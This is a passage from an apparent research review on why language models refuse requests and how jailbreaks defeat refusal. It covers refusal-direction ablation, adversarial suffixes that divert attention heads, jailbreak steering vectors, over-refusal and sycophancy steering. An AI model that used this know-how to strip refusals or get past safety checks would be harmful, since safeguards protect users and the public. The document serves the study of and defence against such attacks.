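Ablation is unlikely to stop refusals simply by damaging the model, because scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics close to what models refuse to discuss, so the direction may affect more than outright refusal.

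It is also unclear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, so the comparison could not separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might stand for harm or danger, and they describe the paper as an existence proof.

The size of each intervention also affects what it shows. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmful prompt has a projection of 6.4 onto r and the average harmless prompt has 1.4. Adding the difference between the averages raises a typical harmless prompt to 6.4, a value that harmful prompts reach without intervention. Ablation reduces a harmful prompt's projection to 0, below the harmless average, at every layer and token. It therefore shows that the model needs something along this direction to refuse, but not what would happen if the projection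 fell only to its usual value for a harmless request.

### How one suffix lowers the refusal signal

Users can't ablate a direction by writing a prompt, so these results explain jailbreaks only if prompts can act on the same direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this with an adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request. They took 128 harmful requests that the smallest Qwen model normally refused and one suffix that worked on that model. They ran each request once unaltered, once with the adversarial suffix, and once with a random suffix of the same length.

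At the last token before the reply, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was high for the unaltered requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level for harmless requests.

They then measured how much each attention head contributed to refusal by projecting its output onto the refusal direction. The top eight contributors normally attended to the harmful request, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix and sharply reduced their contributions.

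This suggests that the suffix draws attention away from the harmful words, so the heads write less along the refusal direction and the model answers. Arditi and colleagues did not test the last step by patching the refusal signal back to its value on the plain request, and they caution that their analysis covers only one suffix in one model.

Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure of the signal. For example, the activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8 onto r and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with r. Adding (4, −3), which is at right angles to r, gives (8, 0). The projection is still 4.8, but the cosine similarity falls to 0.6. A jailbreak could cause such a fall just by adding unrelated content. Because each layer rescales activations before using them, the fall could still weaken the signal that later layers receive, but it would not mean that the model had stopped writing along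 r. The random suffixes control for the effect of adding text in general, but not for everything specific to this suffix.

An earlier study by Andy Zou and others found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues contrast this with their own result. The two findings are compatible if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because a suffix could then suppress refusal while leaving the representation of harmfulness mostly unchanged.

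Later work suggests that the refusal direction is only part of the explanation, even for suffixes. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied what predicts whether a suffix transfers, that is, works in cases it was not built for. Transfer correlated with how strongly the prompt activated the refusal direction and how far the suffix pushed activations away from it. It also correlated with how far the suffix shifted activations at right angles to that direction. This last correlation would have no obvious explanation if suffixes worked only by lowering the refusal signal. Similarity in meaning between prompts predicted transfer only weakly.

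### One correction for many kinds of jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) asked whether different families of jailbreak work in the same way. They combined 352 harmful requests with 25 types of jailbreak, including personas, fiction, restrictions on style, translation and adversarial suffixes, and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the main analysis they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked well on each model.

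For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector by taking the activation at the end of the prompt with the jailbreak, subtracting the activation for the plain request, and averaging the differences over many requests. Unlike the comparison used to find the refusal direction, this one has the same harmful request in both prompts of each pair, so the vector captures what the jailbreak adds.

The differences clustered by jailbreak type, as one would expect if each type had its own effect. But the vectors for different types also resembled one another, with nearly all cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The exceptions were attacks that ask for an encyclopedia article, whose similarities were somewhat lower.

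Suppose all the jailbreak vectors have the same length, and each consists of a shared part plus a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between any two vectors is then the fraction of their squared length that is shared. At 0.5, half of the squared length would be common to all the jailbreaks and half would be specific to each type. So the jailbreaks could share a mechanism and still differ considerably. The shared part could also reflect something incidental, such as most jailbreaks making a prompt longer and more elaborate.

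An intervention is a better test. For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues chose 20 successful examples that they had not used to build the vector, so the success rate without steering was 100%. They subtracted each vector in turn while the model processed these jailbreaks and wrote its responses. Averaged over all the types, including the vector's own, 0% to 13.9% of the jailbreaks still worked. In the three models where they could build a vector from request-specific suffixes, subtracting it stopped every jailbreak in the test set, although the suffixes were gibberish and most of the other attacks were ordinary language. A random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working.

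Adding a vector had the opposite effect. Between 27% and 93% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

These results are impressive for a global explanation, because one correction, computed from a single family of attacks, stops nearly all successful attacks from a dozen families. Ball and colleagues inferred that the jailbreaks share a component. In the abstract of the paper's 2026 version, they cautiously conclude that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

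The caution is justified because subtracting a jailbreak vector, like steering in the toy model, might push the model towards refusal regardless of what the jailbreak had changed. All the test prompts were harmful requests, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have scored perfectly.

### Reduced harmfulness as the common mechanism

Ball and colleagues then tested one possible shared mechanism, that jailbreaks succeed by making the model represent a request as less harmful. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one while keeping most of the words, and took the average difference in activations between the two versions. Adding this direction to the model's activations made it refuse harmless questions. They then measured how much each type of jailbreak lowered the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations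 at the end of the prompt.

Successful jailbreaks lowered it in most of the models. The reduction was largest in the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model and much smaller in MPT 7B. A second version of the direction, averaged over all the tokens of a request, mostly gave smaller reductions.

However, the size of the reduction did not correspond to how often a jailbreak succeeded. The two types that lowered harmfulness most both surround the request with unrelated writing tasks. In the larger Vicuna model, these succeeded 79% and 33% of the time, while one persona attack succeeded 97% of the time. In Qwen, a different persona attack also succeeded 97% of the time, though it reduced harmfulness less.

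This evidence against the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. If a model refuses whenever a signal exceeds a threshold, a jailbreak only needs to lower the signal to just below that threshold, and lowering it further gains nothing. The reported reductions were also averaged over successful jailbreaks only. Comparing successful and failed attempts of the same type would be more informative, because it would show whether harmfulness fell further in the successful ones.

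Still, a type of attack that nearly always works while barely lowering harmfulness needs another explanation. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the harm without this triggering a refusal, or that its training to follow instructions may have a stronger effect. Both resemble jailbreak B in the toy model, where h stays high and the attack succeeds through pressure. They also examined a helpfulness direction in one model, but could not determine how jailbreaks change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They call their evidence on harmfulness correlational and leave the causal question open.

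### Random and reversed directions

Any large enough change to a model's activations may interrupt a jailbreak, so Ball and colleagues also tested a random vector. It stopped between 29% and 43% of jailbreaks that had previously worked, but in some of these cases the model failed to produce any sensible answer. With one persona attack on Qwen, for example, 30% of the jailbreaks still worked under the random vector, and the responses it stopped broke off after a few words. The jailbreak vectors usually produced a direct refusal.

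A much smaller experiment found no clear gap between the chosen direction and the controls. In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained probes for seven functions that, in their view, make up a reasoning process, including following rules, committing to an answer and checking it. They used the probes to build a steering direction meant to strengthen rule-following and checking and to weaken commitment to an answer. They tested it on 12 pairs of prompts. In each pair, a Qwen model had refused the plain version of a harmful request and complied with an adversarial version.

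Steering along the chosen direction stopped 4 of the 12 jailbreaks, cutting the failure rate from 100% to 66.7%. Three other directions each produced the same reduction: a random direction at right angles to the chosen one, its exact reverse, and a "wrong-state" direction that strengthened commitment and weakened rule-following and checking. If the jailbreaks had succeeded because the model had too little of some quantity, reducing it further should not have helped as much as adding to it.

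With 12 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, since a result of 4 out of 12 is compatible with a true recovery rate from about 14% to 61%. The chosen direction was also the only one that raised the internal measures of both rule-following and checking and lowered the overall risk score, though all the changes were small. Ding and colleagues do not attribute the recovered refusals to a unique causal direction. If they had tested only the chosen direction, the 33-point improvement might have looked like evidence for their account of the failures.

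One random direction is a weak control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on steering the events in stories, in which a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. A different random direction might have had a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their steering direction was meant to make the model favour the truthful answer over one that flattered the user. They measured its effect as the change in the model's relative preference between the two answers. They also used 960 alternative directions and, like Sadeghi and Becker, scaled every direction to produce equal side effects on neutral prompts.

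A third of the alternatives were fully random. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√5000 = 0.014, which matches the measured spread. These random directions were almost perpendicular to the chosen one, yet they averaged 26.5% of its effect. None of the 320 matched its effect, and reversing the chosen direction changed the score by −3.9, compared with +4.2 for the original. The effect therefore depended on the direction and its sign, unlike the recoveries in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

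| Study | Measure | Chosen direction | Random direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Jailbreaks stopped | 86–100% | 29–43% | made models answer 27–93% of harmful requests |
| Ding and colleagues | Jailbreaks stopped | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Luo and colleagues | Change in preference for the truthful answer | +4.2 | +1.1 on average | −3.9 |

The other alternatives show how little it means to beat a random direction. Luo and colleagues made some by drawing random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations varied most. They made others by flipping a coin for each pair of training examples to decide which of the two counted as truthful. Many of these directions happened to resemble the chosen one, and their effects rose steeply with even a modest resemblance:

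| Cosine similarity with the chosen direction | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| about 0 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction more than 70 degrees away from the chosen one, with a cosine similarity of 0.30, had nearly three quarters of the chosen direction's effect. Random directions are almost at right angles to the chosen one, so outperforming them does not show that the chosen direction is the only one that works, or that it is the one the model uses.

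This curve is relevant to transfer between jailbreak types, because their vectors have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, which fall on its flat part. If refusal behaves like sycophancy here, a vector from one jailbreak type should have about four fifths as much effect on another type as that type's own vector does, even though the two vectors are some 60 degrees apart. Transfer would then require only moderate overlap, and the rest of each vector could reflect quite different mechanisms. The curve comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so it may not carry over to refusal. Someone could test this with Ball and colleagues' results by plotting the effect of each vector on each type against the cosine similarity between the two types' vectors.

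### Steering against flattery and true statements

Even a direction that clearly beats random controls may not control the behaviour it is named after. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by having a user take both sides of each question. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs might favour cats, but if it also agrees that dogs are better than cats, it is probably just agreeing with the user.

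Buchan tested the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 25 topics. The steering direction was the average activation before the model disagreed with a user minus the average before it agreed. On seven topics, the unsteered model was sycophantic, agreeing 93% of the time, counting users on both sides. On established facts, it rejected the false side and mostly accepted the true one.

Steering with the direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements by 20%. For example, the steered model was less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the Moon landings were real. A standard evaluation would have counted the direction as a success because of the first result. Testing only false claims would not have revealed the second, because the model already agreed with almost none of them before steering.

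Among statements with similar rates of agreement before steering, steering along this direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with established facts by 14%, a gap of about 75 percentage points. A random direction produced a gap of only 7 points on a subset of the items. The direction therefore did not simply make the model disagree more in general, although its effect was not limited to sycophancy.

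The model's activations distinguished flattery from factual agreement. The activations for the two varied along largely different directions, and overlapped less than two random halves of the same data would have. But the steering direction had nearly equal projections onto both sets of activations, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. According to Buchan, the difference could be read from the activations, but adding this direction could not target it. The cause of the large gap in behaviour is unknown. The gap may arise as the model generates its answer, or individual attention heads may carry a distinction that is lost when their outputs are added together.

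The side effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. The main test asked the model to respond as a friend in casual conversation, and without steering the rate of sycophantic agreement was 93%. With a neutral prompt the rate was only 5%, which left little sycophancy to correct. Steering at half the main strength still reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, compared with a drop of only 3% under the casual prompt.

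Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with a different test. For each of 64 facts, they used one prompt in which the user was right and one in which the user was wrong, and they scored two models in two ways. Steering raised the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as expected if the direction made the model oppose users in general. But when human raters judged the written answers, steering one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, raised the rate of correct statements by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did no harm when the user was right. Steering can therefore be selective, though whether it appears so depends partly on the measure.

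Buchan's study is limited mainly to one model and one way of finding a direction. On a Mistral model, the same method reduced agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of selectivity. Buchan also suggests that refusal may be a cleaner case than sycophancy, because Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls it in every model they tried. This is reasonable as a point about refusing as a behaviour, but adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it does not select for harm.

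An equivalent test for jailbreak vectors would put harmless requests inside the same personas, stories and suffixes. If subtracting the vector made the model refuse a disguised request for malware again but still answer a disguised request for a cake recipe, the effect would be more selective than a general increase in refusals. If the model refused both, the vector might still be useful as a defence, but it would explain much less.

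### From control to mediation

For plain harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues come close to showing that the refusal direction is a mediator. Harmful requests raise the projection of the model's activations onto this direction, ablating the direction prevents refusal, and adding the typical difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts causes refusal. The experiments therefore link the prompt to the projection and the projection to the response, although there is some doubt about the size of the interventions, and other directions might also work.

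The evidence on jailbreaks is incomplete. Arditi and colleagues measured a fall in the refusal signal with one suffix in one model, but did not reverse it. Ball and colleagues restored refusal on hundreds of jailbreaks from many families, but they scaled all their vectors to the same length, so the correction did not match what any particular jailbreak had changed. Patching the refusal signal both ways between each jailbreak and its plain request would provide the missing evidence, with changes of the same size along other directions as controls.

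Even that would not explain why the signal fell, as jailbreaks A and B showed in the toy model. The suffix study came closest to explaining this, by tracing the fall in the refusal signal to eight attention heads and what they attended to. A persona attack might lower the same signal through different heads, or it might act later in the network without affecting those eight.

In the smaller Vicuna model, the least effective vector left 36 of 260 jailbreaks working. These 36 may work through a different mechanism, or they may only have needed stronger steering to block them. As with jailbreak C in the toy model, steering more strongly could not show which explanation is correct.

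## Experiments that compare refusal across categories and concepts

Most of the experiments so far treated refusal as one behaviour and studied it using harmful requests. But a chat model also declines to transcribe a recording it can't hear, to say what it had for breakfast, and to answer a question that leaves out essential details. Its refusals of harmful requests may also combine several processes, such as judging a request harmful and deciding to turn it down. If the refusal direction is a blend of these, it can control refusal without being a single cause.

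### Eleven reasons to refuse

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits: unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" questions, which treat the model as a person. Two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer.

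The last category comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Joad and colleagues label this category "over-refusal", but according to their appendix, the prompts on its refusal side are the unsafe ones, so its direction is better understood as another safety direction.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category from 32 prompts that the model should refuse and 32 harmless ones. On Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The paper gives 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range and 26 are higher. Directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of about 0.97 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

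Much of the variety comes from refusals unrelated to harm. Refusals in the six policy categories, which are the ones jailbreaks are meant to defeat, are fairly alike, with an average similarity of 0.77. The average is 0.64 among the four categories about limits and unclear questions, and 0.47 between the two groups.

The source of the prompts also seems to matter. One of the safety directions comes from the CoCoNot dataset, which also supplied all four non-safety categories. This direction is closer to the direction for CoCoNot's indeterminate questions (0.72) than to the safety direction from another dataset, WildGuardMix (0.66). Nearly all the harmless prompts came from WildGuardMix, so a CoCoNot direction includes any difference in style between the two datasets. Joad and colleagues checked that every category covers many topics, which makes topic an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule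 out style.

### Steering at full strength and below

Although the directions differ, steering along them seemed to have almost the same effect. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the model had originally refused half of each. On Gemma, steering along each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones. Results on the other two models were similar, except that the direction for incomplete questions had a much weaker effect.

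This agreement means little because nearly all the reported accuracies were close to 50%, which is the accuracy of a model that refuses everything. Such a model is right about every harmful prompt and wrong about every harmless one. Any direction that can make a model refuse everything will look the same at this strength.

The appendix gives results for Gemma at lower strengths, where the directions are easier to tell apart. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused for five of them:

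| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete questions | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Humanizing questions | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| CoCoNot safety | 27% | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 22% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Some directions are less potent and match the others when the strength doubles, but potency doesn't explain every difference. At a strength of 30, the CoCoNot safety direction led to refusal of 99% of harmful prompts and 56% of harmless ones, while the advice direction led to refusal of 98% and 82%. Joad and colleagues concede in the appendix that the near-identical behaviour is the "high-strength limit" of curves that differ at moderate strengths.

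These figures are useful for comparing directions, but not for measuring change from the unsteered model. The paper reports a starting over-refusal rate of 50%, and adding a refusal direction is unlikely to have lowered it to 20–29%. The corresponding table for Llama has a similar problem. Its starting rates, 44% refusal of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones, imply an accuracy of 59%, but the table gives 71%.

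A shared component could explain why very different directions cause refusal. The XSTest direction and the direction for incomplete questions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.06. Yet each has a similarity of 0.55 with the CoCoNot safety direction, so adding 100 units of either one adds 55 units along the safety direction.

The published figures allow a rough test of whether the four non-safety directions cause refusal only through their overlap with the CoCoNot safety direction. If they do, steering along the humanizing direction at 60 should have the same effect as steering along the safety direction at 60 × 0.59 = 35. Interpolating between the safety direction's results at 30 and 60 predicts an over-refusal rate of 63%, and the observed rate for the humanizing direction was 66%.

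| Direction | Similarity to CoCoNot safety | Predicted at 30 | Observed at 30 | Predicted at 60 | Observed at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 0.59 | 38% | 38% | 63% | 66% |
| Incomplete | 0.55 | 36% | 38% | 60% | 47% |
| Indeterminate | 0.72 | 44% | 40% | 74% | 71% |
| Unsupported | 0.69 | 43% | 38% | 71% | 69% |

The fit is good for such a crude calculation, but the same method fails for the other safety directions. It predicts a refusal rate of 48% for the advice direction at a strength of 30, but the observed rate was 82%. For the XSTest direction, it predicts 36%, but the observed rate was 65%. Those directions must contain something else that causes refusal.

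### Removing refusals one category at a time

Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. Joad and colleagues took harmful and otherwise unsuitable prompts that each model refused, removed one direction, and counted how many refusals disappeared.

| Source of the direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| XSTest | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
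| Humanizing | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Indeterminate | 2.6% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| CoCoNot safety | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Professional advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Mixed, as reported | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
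| Equal mix of all 11, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

Ablating most single-category directions did little, even though adding the same directions had caused refusal almost everywhere. Geometry partly explains this difference. Suppose refusal depends on a direction m, and an experimenter uses another direction whose cosine similarity with m is c. Adding α units of that direction raises the projection onto m by cα, so a large α can compensate for a small c. If an activation lies along m, ablating the other direction reduces its projection onto m by a fraction c², and ablation has no adjustable strength to compensate for a small c. The reduction is 30% when c = 0.55 and 96% when c = 0.98.

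The paper's main text describes the mixed direction as a combination of all 11 categories and treats its 70% to 87% success as evidence of a shared core. The appendix doesn't support that description. The 87.1% for Qwen comes from a direction built only from WildGuardMix prompts, and the figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five draws from a more selectively filtered set. An equal mix of the categories averaged only 35% to 46%, and on Qwen the five draws ranged from 17% to 64%.

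Mixing categories doesn't make a direction general. On Gemma, a direction from one set of WildGuardMix prompts removed 75.8% of refusals, while a direction from another set in the same dataset removed 1.8%. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than most gaps between categories.

The more effective of those two directions gives better evidence that refusal has several parts, because it removed more of the policy refusals (those of harmful requests) than of the refusals about limits and unclear questions. On Gemma, it removed 95.7% of the former and only 25.0% of the latter. The gap was smaller on Qwen (92.4% and 75.7%) and on Llama (64.5% and 53.3%).

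### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues propose that all refusals draw on a shared core of SAE latents, and that a tail of more specialised latents determines the wording. This would explain why the different directions have similar effects. The researchers scored each latent by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A latent active on 80% of the first group and 10% of the second would score 0.7.

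They then listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each category, out of 16,384 in Gemma's SAE. At the middle of the three layers they examined, 893 latents were on all 11 lists. Two lists drawn at random would share about 61.

However, a cut-off of 1,000 is high, because an SAE keeps few latents active at a time. Many of the 1,000 may have scored close to zero, and if many tied, the tie-breaking rule could have put the same ones on every list. The steering experiments used only the top 10 latents for each category, and the overlap among those would be better evidence about whether there is a core that affects behaviour.

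The shared latents are also hard to name. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each latent from the prompts that activated it most. One latent's label changed with the source of the prompts. It was about missing external content when the prompts came from all the datasets, malware and doxxing when they came from the crime category, and transcribing attached media when they came from the unsupported requests. The latent could be one abstract feature with several uses, or it could have no single meaning.

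The reasons in steered models' refusals provide evidence for the tail. On Gemma, the humanizing direction produced only refusals that cited the model's own limitations, and the WildGuardMix safety direction produced only refusals that cited safety. The pattern was weaker on Llama, where safety was the most common reason even with the humanizing direction (48% of responses).

A further test on Gemma held the topic fixed by rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities. The researchers built a new direction from these rewrites, and steering with it raised the number of refusals that cited limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites had no such effect, and three rewrites the other way changed only 4 to 7 responses out of 50. The directions can encode the reason for a refusal, but not reliably.

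### Correct and mistaken refusals

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that over-refusal, the main drawback of steering towards refusal, isn't just too much of the ordinary refusal signal. A small reduction in that signal may therefore not correct it.

The experiments used legitimate tasks applied to sensitive text, such as translating a violent sentence or classifying its sentiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for correct ones. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied from task to task. Ablating the direction for correct refusals lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced mistaken refusals by less. Correcting each task separately eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

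Maskey and colleagues conclude that correct refusals share one direction while mistaken refusals need several. Their data may exaggerate the contrast, because the mistaken refusals came from four different tasks, whereas the harmful requests were mostly direct instructions, which vary less in form. A probe separated the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, and they acknowledge that it may have relied on superficial differences in the text.

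Joad and colleagues found an even weaker relationship on Gemma. The direction from harmless prompts that the model answered to harmless prompts that it wrongly refused had an average similarity of 0.10 with the standard refusal direction. In the toy model, this would be like raising r through some third quantity instead of through h. A developer who wants fewer mistaken refusals would need to find that quantity, because lowering r for all prompts also weakens correct refusals.

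### Refusal cones

Difference-in-means gives one direction for each pair of prompt sets. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by optimisation. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to remove refusals of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

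The best single optimised directions were more precise than difference-in-means directions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 61.1% without intervention, 52.8% after ablating the difference-in-means direction, and 56.7% after ablating the optimised one. On XSTest, steering with the optimised direction made the model refuse more harmful requests at any given rate of over-refusal. Some of the side effects in earlier experiments therefore came from the method used to find the direction.

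Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They defined a cone from N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). A cone counts as a refusal cone only if every direction inside it passes both tests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, and larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone worked poorly.

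A cone does not by itself show that a model has several mechanisms. Suppose a model uses only the direction m = (0.71, 0.71), which runs through the middle of the two-dimensional cone. Adding any direction in the cone raises the projection onto m. If an activation lies along m, ablating b₁ halves its projection onto m, and ablating a direction nearer the middle removes more. If half the projection is too little for refusal, every direction in the cone passes both tests even though the model uses just one.

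In five dimensions, ablating a direction at the edge of such a cone would remove only a fifth of the signal, so the edges should degrade first, and Wollschläger and colleagues report that they tend to. This pattern is consistent with a single central direction, although several mechanisms of unequal strength might also produce it.

### Independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that orthogonal directions can still belong to one mechanism. Removing one direction from an activation leaves the activation's projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers may use one to compute the other. To test this, they found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

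They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if ablating v leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and u unchanged at every layer, and the same holds with u and v swapped:

cos(x, u) = cos(x with v ablated, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x with u ablated, v)

Here "x with v ablated" includes all the effects of the ablation in earlier layers. In the toy model, h and c are independent in roughly this sense, because changing one doesn't change the other. But h and r are not independent, because r depends on h.

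The search produced several directions that were approximately independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each removed more refusals than a random direction, though later ones were less effective. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ablating more of these directions at once removed more refusals, and ablating four or more outperformed ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar gain. If the independent directions were copies of one mechanism, ablating additional ones should have had less effect on refusals.

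The researchers also tested whether a prompt could act on these directions. They optimised adversarial suffixes partly to suppress the first independent direction, and the suffixes both suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that text can affect the direction, but not that ordinary jailbreaks do, since the researchers chose the target in advance.

The researchers enforced this standard only at the last token of harmful requests, so the directions could interact elsewhere. They also trained every direction towards the same target responses, which the difference-in-means direction had helped to generate, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used a faster method and also found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces, including in Qwen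 3 models that write out their reasoning. It is still unclear how the subspaces found by different methods are related.

In the small Gemma model, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this removed more refusals than repeatedly sampling responses under one fixed direction. The result matters for local explanations because it suggests that the most effective direction varies between prompts, which an average over prompts would hide.

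### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Researchers can also divide the refusal direction by what it represents. The original comparison mixed harm with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. The difference in mean activations gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2,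 they reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so this effect alone doesn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion test, in which they followed the instruction with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Here "No" sounds like a refusal but means that the request is harmless.

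For a harmless request such as how to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is convincing because a direction that merely encouraged refusal would not have produced it.

The second result is harder to interpret. For a harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The direction may simply favour negative words. If so, it could have altered the model's judgment of a harmless request without changing the answer, because any push towards "Certainly" would have had to overcome a push towards "No". In replies to readers of an online post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers suggest that the direction mostly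 encodes the output of refusal words, which is shallower than a decision to decline.

The choice of token is another possible confound. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined harm directions read at the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained the projections onto the harm direction. A direction read there could therefore partly reflect whether a request ends in a full stop or a question mark. After correction for the final token, projections still had an average correlation of 0.74 between models trained on the same data, so the ending was not the only stable signal. Punctuation also would not easily explain the answers in the reply-inversion test.

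The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This can be reconciled with the 11 different refusal directions, because many of those concern refusals unrelated to harm, and the policy directions had an average similarity of 0.77. Several different judgments about harm could therefore feed into a broadly shared refusal signal.

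### Which part each jailbreak suppresses

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could act on either. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but that the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. A detector built from the harmfulness signal flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken a Qwen 2 model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged 17.8%. For most of these prompts, the model answered even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

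Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three families of attack directly. They measured projections onto both directions before the reply began, and onto similar directions computed from the first 32 tokens of the reply. At layer 27 of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, successful attacks had different profiles:

| Attack family | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
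|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | high | suppressed | strong |
| Semantic rewriting | suppressed | active | strong |
| Code obfuscation | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

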